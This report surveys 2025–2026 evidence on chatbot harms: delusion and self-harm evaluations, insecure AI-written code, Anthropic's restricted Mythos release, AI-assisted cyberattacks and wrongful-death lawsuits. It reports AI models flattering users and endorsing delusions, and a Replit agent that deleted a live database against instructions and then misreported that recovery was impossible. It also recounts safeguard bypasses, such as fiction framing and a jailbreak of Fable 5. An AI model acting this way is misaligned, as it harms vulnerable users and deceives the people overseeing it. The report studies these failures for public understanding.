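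A low overall failure rate can still hide serious harm. The people in the hardest conversations may be the ones in most danger. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT failed only 0.4% of them, that would be several thousand people.

### A simulation from 2025

Outside researchers were already testing for these problems before OpenAI's update. In September 2025, *The Psychogenic Machine*, by Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations with 12 user messages each. The imaginary user begins by sounding lonely, anxious or curious, then develops a delusion, withdraws from other people and finally seeks help with something dangerous. A clinician wrote two versions of each story, one in which the user states the belief and the plan openly and one in which the user disguises them as ordinary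 requests.

A language model scored each reply from 0 (challenged the delusion) to 2 (agreed with it or built on it). The average was 0.91. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 0.26, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, at 1.34. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.42, a large improvement on GPT-4o's 1.08. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the chatbot never suggested that the user seek help.

The models did significantly worse when the user disguised the delusion and the plan. They also suggested help less often when the danger was financial ruin, isolation or violence against someone else than when it was suicide. Developers had been training models on suicide for years, but this training apparently did not carry over well to other dangers.

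The scripts limit what the study can show. A real user might reconsider after a sensible reply, but the scripted one continues towards the same end whatever the chatbot writes. At twelve messages, the conversations are also far shorter than those families have found. The models are now old, so the scores are mainly useful as a record of how chatbots performed in 2025.

### DelusionEval

A more realistic test used chat logs that Stanford researchers had collected from people harmed by chatbots. In August 2026, *DelusionEval*, by Moore, Mock and colleagues, used the logs of 18 of these people to find out how newer models would have replied.

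They cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm. For each behaviour, they kept up to 50 stretches in which the original chatbot had clearly shown it. This gave 677 conversation histories, 589 of them distinct, because some were used for more than one behaviour.

1. The researchers give a model the original transcript up to one of the user's messages, and the model writes the next reply.
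2. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores the reply for the behaviour, with the same scale and thresholds as in the researchers' first study of the logs.
3. The researchers discard the reply and return to the original transcript, which they extend to the user's next message.

Every model therefore receives the same messages, which makes the comparison fair. But the test cannot show whether a better reply would have changed what the user wrote next.

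The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows some of the results as percentages of replies. Each column uses different conversations, so the columns are not comparable.

| Who wrote the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
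| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

When the researchers retested GPT-4o, it did far better than the original chatbots, even though GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. A second attempt was likely to look better because the researchers had deliberately picked the worst parts of the logs and a model's replies vary. GPT-4o's retest result is therefore the fairer baseline for judging progress. Moore and colleagues add that the replay leaves out things like ChatGPT's memory and system prompt. If these made the original replies worse, the test underestimates how badly some real products behave.

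GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in 1.2% of replies, against 36.7% for GPT-4o, and discouraged self-harm more than twice as often as GPT-4o did. These results are better evidence of progress than OpenAI's own scores because outsiders designed the test and used real conversations, although OpenAI and Google helped to fund the work.

The other companies' models improved on GPT-4o by less, or not at all. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions much more often than GPT-4o. Some newer models also did worse than older ones from the same company. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed delusional behaviours in about half of their replies, compared with about a third for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or claimed a special bond about twice as often as the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5.

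Letting a model reason before it answered made little difference. One of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes justified a harmful reply in its reasoning by treating the conversation as fiction. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story the user's love had brought it to life.

A model can also avoid endorsing delusions and still be little help in a crisis. The smallest Qwen model endorsed delusions in 9.0% of replies, a lower rate than Claude Opus 4.7's, but discouraged self-harm in just 5.7%.

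GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies, which rose to 41.1% when the researchers put 350 earlier messages from the same conversation in front of each history. Extra messages also made delusional replies more common. The effect persisted when the researchers adjusted for how often the original chatbot had behaved that way, so the model was not only copying the earlier replies.

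OpenAI's figure of more than 95% reliability in long conversations does not contradict this, because it came from different models and mostly concerned requests for self-harm instructions. Refusing to give such instructions is easier than bringing a conversation back from a shared delusion. But DelusionEval puts GPT-5.4 in an unnatural position by having it take over after another chatbot has flattered the user for hundreds of messages. A conversation that GPT-5.4 had conducted from the start might never have reached that point.

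The results also rest on few people, and the histories for discouraging self-harm come from only six. To protect users' privacy, the researchers replaced names with invented ones, sometimes adding professional titles that look odd in a casual chat. A model could have used these to identify the conversation as a test.

Anthropic had run a similar test in 2025, in which its Claude 4.5 models took over real conversations that had already gone wrong. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. The same models had done very well on single messages about suicide. Although the two tests covered different subjects, the contrast suggests that a good first answer is weak evidence of a model's ability to recover from a bad conversation.

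### Tests in the second half of 2026

On 31 August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published what it called the most expansive independent test so far. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role play about suicide.

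In the Oxford medical experiment, simulated patients had predicted real people's results poorly. Transluce tried to reduce this problem by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Transluce also had special access to study how the chatbot apps differ from the APIs that most outsiders test.

Fiction is difficult for safeguards to handle because most people who ask for a dark story only want a story, but some don't. Tristan Roberts got answers about weapons by saying he was writing a book, and Jonathan Gavalas's conversations with Gemini continued as role play until his death.

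OpenAI's newer tests include conversations in which no single message reveals what the user intends. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved significantly on all of its tests of this kind for self-harm and violence. With the rules for under-18s switched on, Astra also did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of teenage safety. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

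Five weeks later, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI had compared the new model with the last one, while Common Sense Media judged whether the product was safe enough for teenagers. A model can improve in every category without meeting that standard, so the two verdicts are compatible.

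Anthropic's results in 2026 were less consistent. In July, the company found that Claude Opus 5 was about as good as its predecessor on user wellbeing, but that its answers in conversations about harm reduction were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should be. Extra detail about drugs could be dangerous in a case like Sam Nelson's. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. It had both sets of results before releasing the models. Newer models are therefore not always safer, and developers need to repeat these tests for every release.

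### What the safeguards cost

A chatbot can avoid giving a bad answer about suicide by refusing to discuss it, but then it fails people who want to talk. Recent results suggest that developers can reduce both problems at once. In DelusionEval, only 5.4% of replies were refusals, so models did not improve mainly by declining to answer. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental warnings, and handled harmful requests more safely.

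Tests that cover only emergencies can encourage too much caution. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, which left it unclear how well chatbots help with everyday stress or a difficult relationship. The company developed its new test with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and used it the following month in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026).

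Removing a companion chatbot can hurt people who depend on it, as happened with Replika in 2023. Character.AI lowered its time limit for teenagers over a few weeks so they could adjust, but lonely teenagers still lost a confidant when access ended. There is little evidence on how these teenagers, or GPT-4o's most attached users, fared afterwards, so nobody can say whether the withdrawals prevented more harm than they caused.

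Age prediction always misclassifies some people. In an invented example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the software identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people under the teenage rules would be adults, and it would still miss 10 minors. A stricter setting would miss fewer minors but restrict more adults.

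Those adults then have to choose between a limited chatbot and proving their age. Identity documents attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted for age checks. People who talk to a chatbot about an illness or their marriage may be especially reluctant to link their face to the account.

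Users can also switch to another AI model, as Jesse Van Rootselaar wrote that she would after ChatGPT became more cautious. Switching can make a large difference, since in DelusionEval Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4 on the same conversations. Even after February 2026, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to other companies through its API.

Some users may switch to chatbots with weaker safeguards, so a fall in harmful conversations on ChatGPT could overstate the fall across all chatbots. This is a weak argument against safeguards, because many users will stay with the product they know. Laws that require safeguards from every company could narrow the gap between ChatGPT and other chatbots, though they would do little about models that people can download and run on their own computers.

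## 2026: security flaws that chatbots write and find

People also use chatbots to write software, and a mistake in that software can harm people who never took part in the conversation. A model that can write programs can also search existing ones for mistakes that attackers could exploit. Because of this second ability, in 2026 Anthropic held back a finished model, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept some of their models' discoveries secret.

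### Code that works but is not safe

A program can do everything its owner asked for and still have a security flaw. An online shop might take orders correctly while letting one customer read another's address. The owner checks that the shop takes orders, so the flaw can stay hidden until someone looks for it.

Researchers were measuring security flaws in AI-written code before ChatGPT existed. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They gave it 89 unfinished programs, each chosen because completing it could easily introduce a well-known kind of flaw. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs had a flaw.

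Two early experiments had different results on how much this matters in practice. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave some of their 47 participants an assistant built on an OpenAI model. Those participants wrote less secure code than the others and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave 58 student programmers a task in C. Students with an assistant made critical security mistakes at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. Both studies were small, and the tasks differed, so the assistant's effect may depend on what people use it for.

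By 2025 researchers could compare many models on the same tasks. Veracode, which sells code-checking tools, published its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write the server-side code for a web application.

| Test | How the models produced the code | How the testers counted flaws | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, 2021 | Copilot completed programs at risky points | An automatic scanner and manual inspection | About 40% |
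| Veracode, 2025 | More than 100 models did 80 tasks that allowed a safe or an unsafe solution | The company's own scanner | 45% |
| *BaxBench*, 2025 | Models wrote whole server programs from a description, in 392 tasks | The researchers ran real attacks on each program that worked | About half of the working programs |

A scanner can raise false alarms and miss flaws it does not recognise. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but the researchers could find only the kinds of flaw they had written attacks for, so the *BaxBench* figure is probably too low. None of the figures measures how much AI-written code is insecure overall, because the testers chose tasks where mistakes were likely. The testers also did not give the same tasks to human programmers, who write plenty of insecure code too.

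But a finished application may contain many risky tasks. If a model got each one wrong 45% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, about 95% of applications with five such tasks would have at least one flaw. Real mistakes are not independent, and a careful programmer would catch some of them.

The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones are much better programmers, but their code may still be unsafe. Veracode found that newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was no more secure. One possible reason is that a model trained on whether its code passes ordinary tests gets the same reward for working code whether or not it is secure.

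### A deleted database, July 2025

An AI coding agent can also cause damage directly, by running commands instead of only suggesting code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, was building an application with Replit's agent. Although he had told it to change nothing without his permission, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not get the data back.

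The evidence is good, because Lemkin posted the agent's messages and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The lasting harm was small, since Lemkin recovered the records and no outsider had taken them. Replit then separated the database the agent works on from the one customers use. It had relied on a model to follow instructions that ordinary software could have enforced. Cline had done the same with its bug-sorting system, which could run commands it did not need.

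### How a model searches for flaws

To search for flaws, a model usually starts by reading a copy of a program's code and looking for places where the program fails to check something it should, such as information from a stranger. It then writes a test, runs the program on an isolated computer and watches for a crash or a leak. If nothing happens, it revises its guess and tries again. If something does happen, a person or another model has to confirm that an attacker could cause it, because false reports waste the maintainers' time.

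Human experts have long worked in much the same way, but there are few of them, and each can read only a limited amount of code. A company can run many copies of a model at once, day and night.

Anthropic attributes its models' skill at finding security flaws to their general ability to understand and modify complex software. If that is right, a developer cannot easily make a model better at programming without also making it better at finding flaws, and can only control who uses that skill and for what.

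Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software normally tells its maker privately and publishes the details later, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Anthropic describes the usual timetable as publication 90 days after the discovery or, if the maker releases a fix before then, about 45 days after the fix. The deadline puts pressure on slow makers, and the delay after a fix gives users time to install it.

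As a result, outsiders learn late what a model can do. Under this timetable, a flaw that a model found on 7 April could remain secret until 6 July.

A program's maker can use a report of a flaw to fix it, and an attacker could use the same report to exploit it. Even the fix can reveal the flaw, since an attacker can compare the old version of the program with the new one. Organisations that are slow to update can therefore be in more danger after the maker fixes the flaw than before.

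Defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and a flaw is gone for good once they have fixed it and everyone has installed the fix. But they have to deal with every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. According to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, faster discovery could also leave organisations less time to respond. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", meaning a rush of updates as AI uncovers many old flaws in quick succession.

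### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to partners that maintain or protect important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It did not put the model on general sale.

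*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model's 244-page system card was the first Anthropic had published without also selling the model. Simon Willison, who has no part in the project, thought the software industry needed the time to prepare and wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026).

By early June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations.

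A sceptic could reply that Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are formidable. It charged Glasswing participants two and a half times what it later charged the public for a model of the same class. But it also gave up general sales for two months, which is hard to explain if it did not believe in the danger. There is also some support from outside the company. The project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, cited this when arguing that AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, though he did not say how many of the Linux flaws AI had found.

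Anthropic widened access in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 partners |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, if they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | The public, with safeguards |
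| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that apply and pass a verification programme |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, passes requests on some topics, including cybersecurity, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic made the safeguards cautious, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In Mythos 5, the company lifted the safeguards in some areas so that defenders could use the model's full ability.

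Within weeks someone found a way around the safeguards, which prompted US export controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Poireault reports that the models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

By November, an organisation no longer had to be a chosen partner to use Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that those doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access. Verifying applicants instead of choosing partners gives more defenders access, including those too small to be invited in April, but it also gives dishonest applicants more chances to get in.

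### Weaknesses in cryptography

A software maker can fix a faulty program with an update. A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, can be much harder to fix. If the mathematics itself is weak, every program that uses it has to switch to another method, and some of those programs run on devices that nobody has updated for years.

In July 2026, Anthropic described an attack on HAWK that one of its researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. HAWK is a proposed method of signing digital documents that is meant to resist future quantum computers. The attack halved its "effective keysize". If a system took 2^128 steps to break, for example, halving its key size would reduce that to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Anthropic published the whole method along with working code. This was safe because HAWK was only a candidate in a competition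 to choose new standards, and the competition is meant to expose such weaknesses.

RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers were multiplied together. Longer numbers, or keys, are harder to break. In early November Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses affecting older 1024-bit keys within weeks. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) reported that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

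At the end of the month, rumours spread that an AI company had found a serious cryptography vulnerability. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that a group of 21 cryptography experts appeared to be preparing a statement. Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining claims that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed part of this in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around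 their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe was imminent. The companies did not name the affected methods, so outsiders cannot check this or tell from the statement whether the rumour about 2048-bit RSA is true. The companies' changes to their own systems may be more informative. They had planned to replace the older cryptography over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. That timetable suggests a serious danger, but not one they expect within days. Replacing the old methods will not protect messages that a spy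 has already copied and stored to read later.

People disagree about whether AI research into cryptography should continue. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 7 December 2026) relays reports from Axios and Reuters that the US government asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause it and that all three did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. But the joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

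Both arguments have merit. A pause leaves less for a thief to steal, and the companies have already told people to replace the older methods, which is the main thing defenders need to know. But if a rival finds another weakness first, nobody will have warned the public about it. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs separately, which suggests that others with similar models could find weaknesses too.

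### Attacks in autumn 2026

Criminals had meanwhile begun using AI for attacks that required no new discoveries. On 24 November the NCSC published a post by Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the post reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

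The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model carry out the steps of an attack by itself. Security professionals originally built these tools to test their clients' defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

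The NCSC said these tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They could find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The tools were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the agency warned that future ones might be stealthier.

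This evidence does not connect the attacks to the flaws that Mythos and similar models were finding. Earlier that month, British officials had said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered. The autumn attacks mostly harmed organisations that had neglected ordinary precautions. Many organisations neglect them, so the danger was still real. David Chismon, one of the post's three authors, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. He thought automatic defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

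A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) took a sharper tone, warning that progress in the leading models had changed the risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network in which the testers had planted no flaws. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

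The two posts conflict less than their titles suggest, because in November the NCSC described what attackers were doing, often with cheap models, and in December it described what the best models could do in a test. Restricted release is meant to keep attackers from using the best models until defenders have fixed their systems. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic itself did not expect attackers to lag behind for long.

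### Why developers tested for hacking before flattery

Anthropic knew before release that Mythos Preview could find serious security flaws, and changed its plans. A year earlier, OpenAI had released its flattering GPT-4o update without testing for sycophancy. Some explanations for this difference are more convincing than others.

One reason is that hacking is easier to measure. An attack on a test system either works or fails, and software can check the result. Flattery is a matter of degree, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a supportive reply has gone too far. This explains why tests of hacking are better, but not why OpenAI had no sycophancy test, since other researchers had published usable ones.

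Another explanation is that companies saw hacking as the greater danger. A single flaw in an operating system can affect millions of people, including the company's own staff and customers, and governments watch such risks closely. Hacking is also a direct harm by malicious users, which is mostly what OpenAI's launch-blocking tests covered. A user flattered by a chatbot is not malicious and may be delighted with the product. This explanation is the most persuasive because the priority was already in OpenAI's rules before the update.

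A less charitable explanation is commercial. A test that finds a remarkable ability also advertises the model, and Anthropic could sell that ability to defenders. A sycophancy test could only have counted against an update that users in OpenAI's trial preferred. No document shows that anyone skipped the test for this reason, but incentives can influence which tests a company builds.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to OpenAI because it sets OpenAI's failure in April 2025 against another company's caution in April 2026. By then, OpenAI had promised to test for sycophancy too.

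Insecure code is a useful test of these explanations. Software can detect many security flaws automatically, so if developers neglect them, difficulty of measurement cannot be the main reason. Yet insecure code has more in common with flattery than with hacking, because the user has no bad intentions, gets something that appears to work and is likely to approve of it. The measurements from 2021 to 2025 came from universities and the security company Veracode, whose results suggest that developers were making faster progress on whether the code ran, which users could see, than on whether it was secure, which they could not.

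## May 2025 to December 2026: courts, attorneys general and new laws

By early December 2026, no court was known to have found a chatbot maker liable for a death. Some families had settled and others were still waiting for trial. Most of the cases depend on whether courts treat a chatbot's answers as speech, which American law strongly protects, or treat the chatbot as a product whose maker can be held liable for bad design.

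### Speech or product

American courts faced a similar question about books long before chatbots. Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not hold the publisher liable under product liability law, because that law did not cover the ideas in the book. The court contrasted the book with navigation charts for pilots, which other courts had treated as products because people use them as tools, like a compass.

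A chatbot resembles both. Its answer about a drug can read like a page from a reference book, but no author wrote it. The software composed it for one person, and the company chose the rewards, memory and filters that shaped it.

When Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, the company compared its chatbots' output to books. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, it said courts had consistently dismissed claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that users have a right to receive what its chatbots write, an argument that does not require chatbots to have rights of their own. The company's lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, MTSU reported.

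On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which is narrower than Courthouse News's summary that she had ruled language models are not speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses her qualifier and describes her as uncomfortable with the new legal questions.

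The free-speech group FIRE complains in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge gave the First Amendment only "a cursory analysis". The group has reason to worry, because a government that could order a company to change what its chatbot says about death might try to change what it says about politics. But treating the output as speech would not end every lawsuit, because Americans can already sue over fraud, defamation and a professional's careless advice, all of which consist of words.

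According to Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about ideas expressed in it. A missing age check counts as a defect. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it results from how a company trains its model, but users encounter it only as words. Courts will have to decide whether a family's complaint about sycophancy concerns the app's design or the ideas it expresses.

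### What a plaintiff has to prove

The rules differ between states. In California, where families have brought most of the cases against OpenAI, a plaintiff can claim strict liability, negligence or both. Strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, regardless of how careful the company was, while negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Pointing to a safer alternative helps the plaintiff. Vandana Joshi's complaint over the Florida State University shooting lists several, including measures against sycophancy, human review of dangerous conversations and pausing a release when tests reveal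 a hazard. OpenAI's later models may also help plaintiffs show that a safer design was possible. California allows evidence of later improvements in strict liability cases, but federal courts generally do not allow it as proof of a defect.

To win a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the company knew of a risk, or could have known of it from the science of the time, and failed to warn people adequately. The lack of a warning must also have contributed to the harm. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers, and Conway found this enough for the claim to continue. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would not alert a parent to the risk that a child might fall in love with it.

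**Foreseeability.** In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself. He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which specific risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. OpenAI's long history of testing for self-harm therefore helps families suing over a suicide more than families suing over a murder.

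OpenAI acknowledged only after Adam Raine's death that its safeguards were weak in long conversations, so his parents need earlier written evidence to prove what the company knew before he died.

**Cause.** The plaintiff has to show that the chatbot more likely than not contributed substantially to the harm. Statistics alone may not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a large group would have died by suicide without chatbots, and that chatbots raised the number to 150. Chatbots would then account for one in three of the deaths, so a chatbot would probably not be the cause of any given death. The probability exceeds one half only if chatbots more than double the risk. American courts have sometimes used this threshold as a rule of thumb in cases about medicines and chemicals. Nobody has measured how much chatbots raise the risk, so families rely on logs and witnesses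 to show what happened to one person.

Companies mostly defend themselves by citing misuse, the user's prior illness or free speech. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine broke its terms of use, but a maker usually has to allow for misuse it can foresee, and teenagers predictably try to get around restrictions. Under California law, a jury that finds the user partly to blame can reduce the damages instead of rejecting the claim.

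Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI used the argument from prior illness against the Raines to dispute causation. An existing illness does not excuse a defendant who makes it worse, but it makes it easier to argue that the death would have happened anyway. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's earlier actions, though there are exceptions.

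### The Garcia case ends without a trial

At this early stage, Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. She allowed claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive business practices to proceed. She dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally caused her emotional distress, because their alleged conduct was directed at her son.

Google remained a defendant. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing power for Character.AI, and the judge thought this could make it liable as the maker of a component. If other courts agreed, a company that supplies a model or the machines to run it could share liability for another firm's chatbot.

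The company needed permission to appeal early, and Conway refused it in July 2025. On 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement. Character.AI and Google also settled similar cases in Texas, Colorado and New York, including one brought by the family of the 13-year-old girl in Colorado. They did not disclose the financial terms. According to an account Rinkerman quotes, the companies committed to new safety features for users under 18.

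The settlements spared the families a trial. As a result, no jury weighed the evidence on causation, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

### The coordinated cases in California

In November 2025 two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, brought seven suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned the deaths by suicide of Zane Shamblin, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, 26-year-old Joshua Enneking and 48-year-old Joseph Ceccanti. The plaintiffs in the other three suits, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, alleged psychological harm. The Shamblins' complaint blames their son's mental illness and death on ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

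The plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle these suits and the Raines' together. Their motion, reproduced with the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes the alleged defects as features: memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going and constant availability. This framing focuses the complaint on choices the company made for every user rather than on any single sentence ChatGPT wrote.

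Some of the suits also rely on criminal law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the eight original cases include claims of "negligence per se", in which breaking a law meant to protect people counts as evidence of carelessness. The motion cites California's statutes on involuntary manslaughter and on aiding suicide.

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate the cases, by then 12. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over the killing of Soelberg's mother. Coordination avoids conflicting rulings on the same questions, but Murphy also put all the cases on hold until a new judge took over, so families who had sued first had to wait for the rest.

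The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law, while the families argue that it is a product whose makers put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. None of the 33 suits is known to have gone to trial, and it is unclear when the first will.

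One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions and did not end the conversation when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. In several other suits, OpenAI has responded that the user had an older version of ChatGPT that it has since withdrawn. In this case, the court may have to consider a newer model with newer safeguards, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February and, according to the suit, Mathias first expressed suicidal thoughts in late March.

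Tech Justice Law (2026) says that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports this, it would weaken the defence of prior illness. However, families and investigators do not always know what a teenager is going through.

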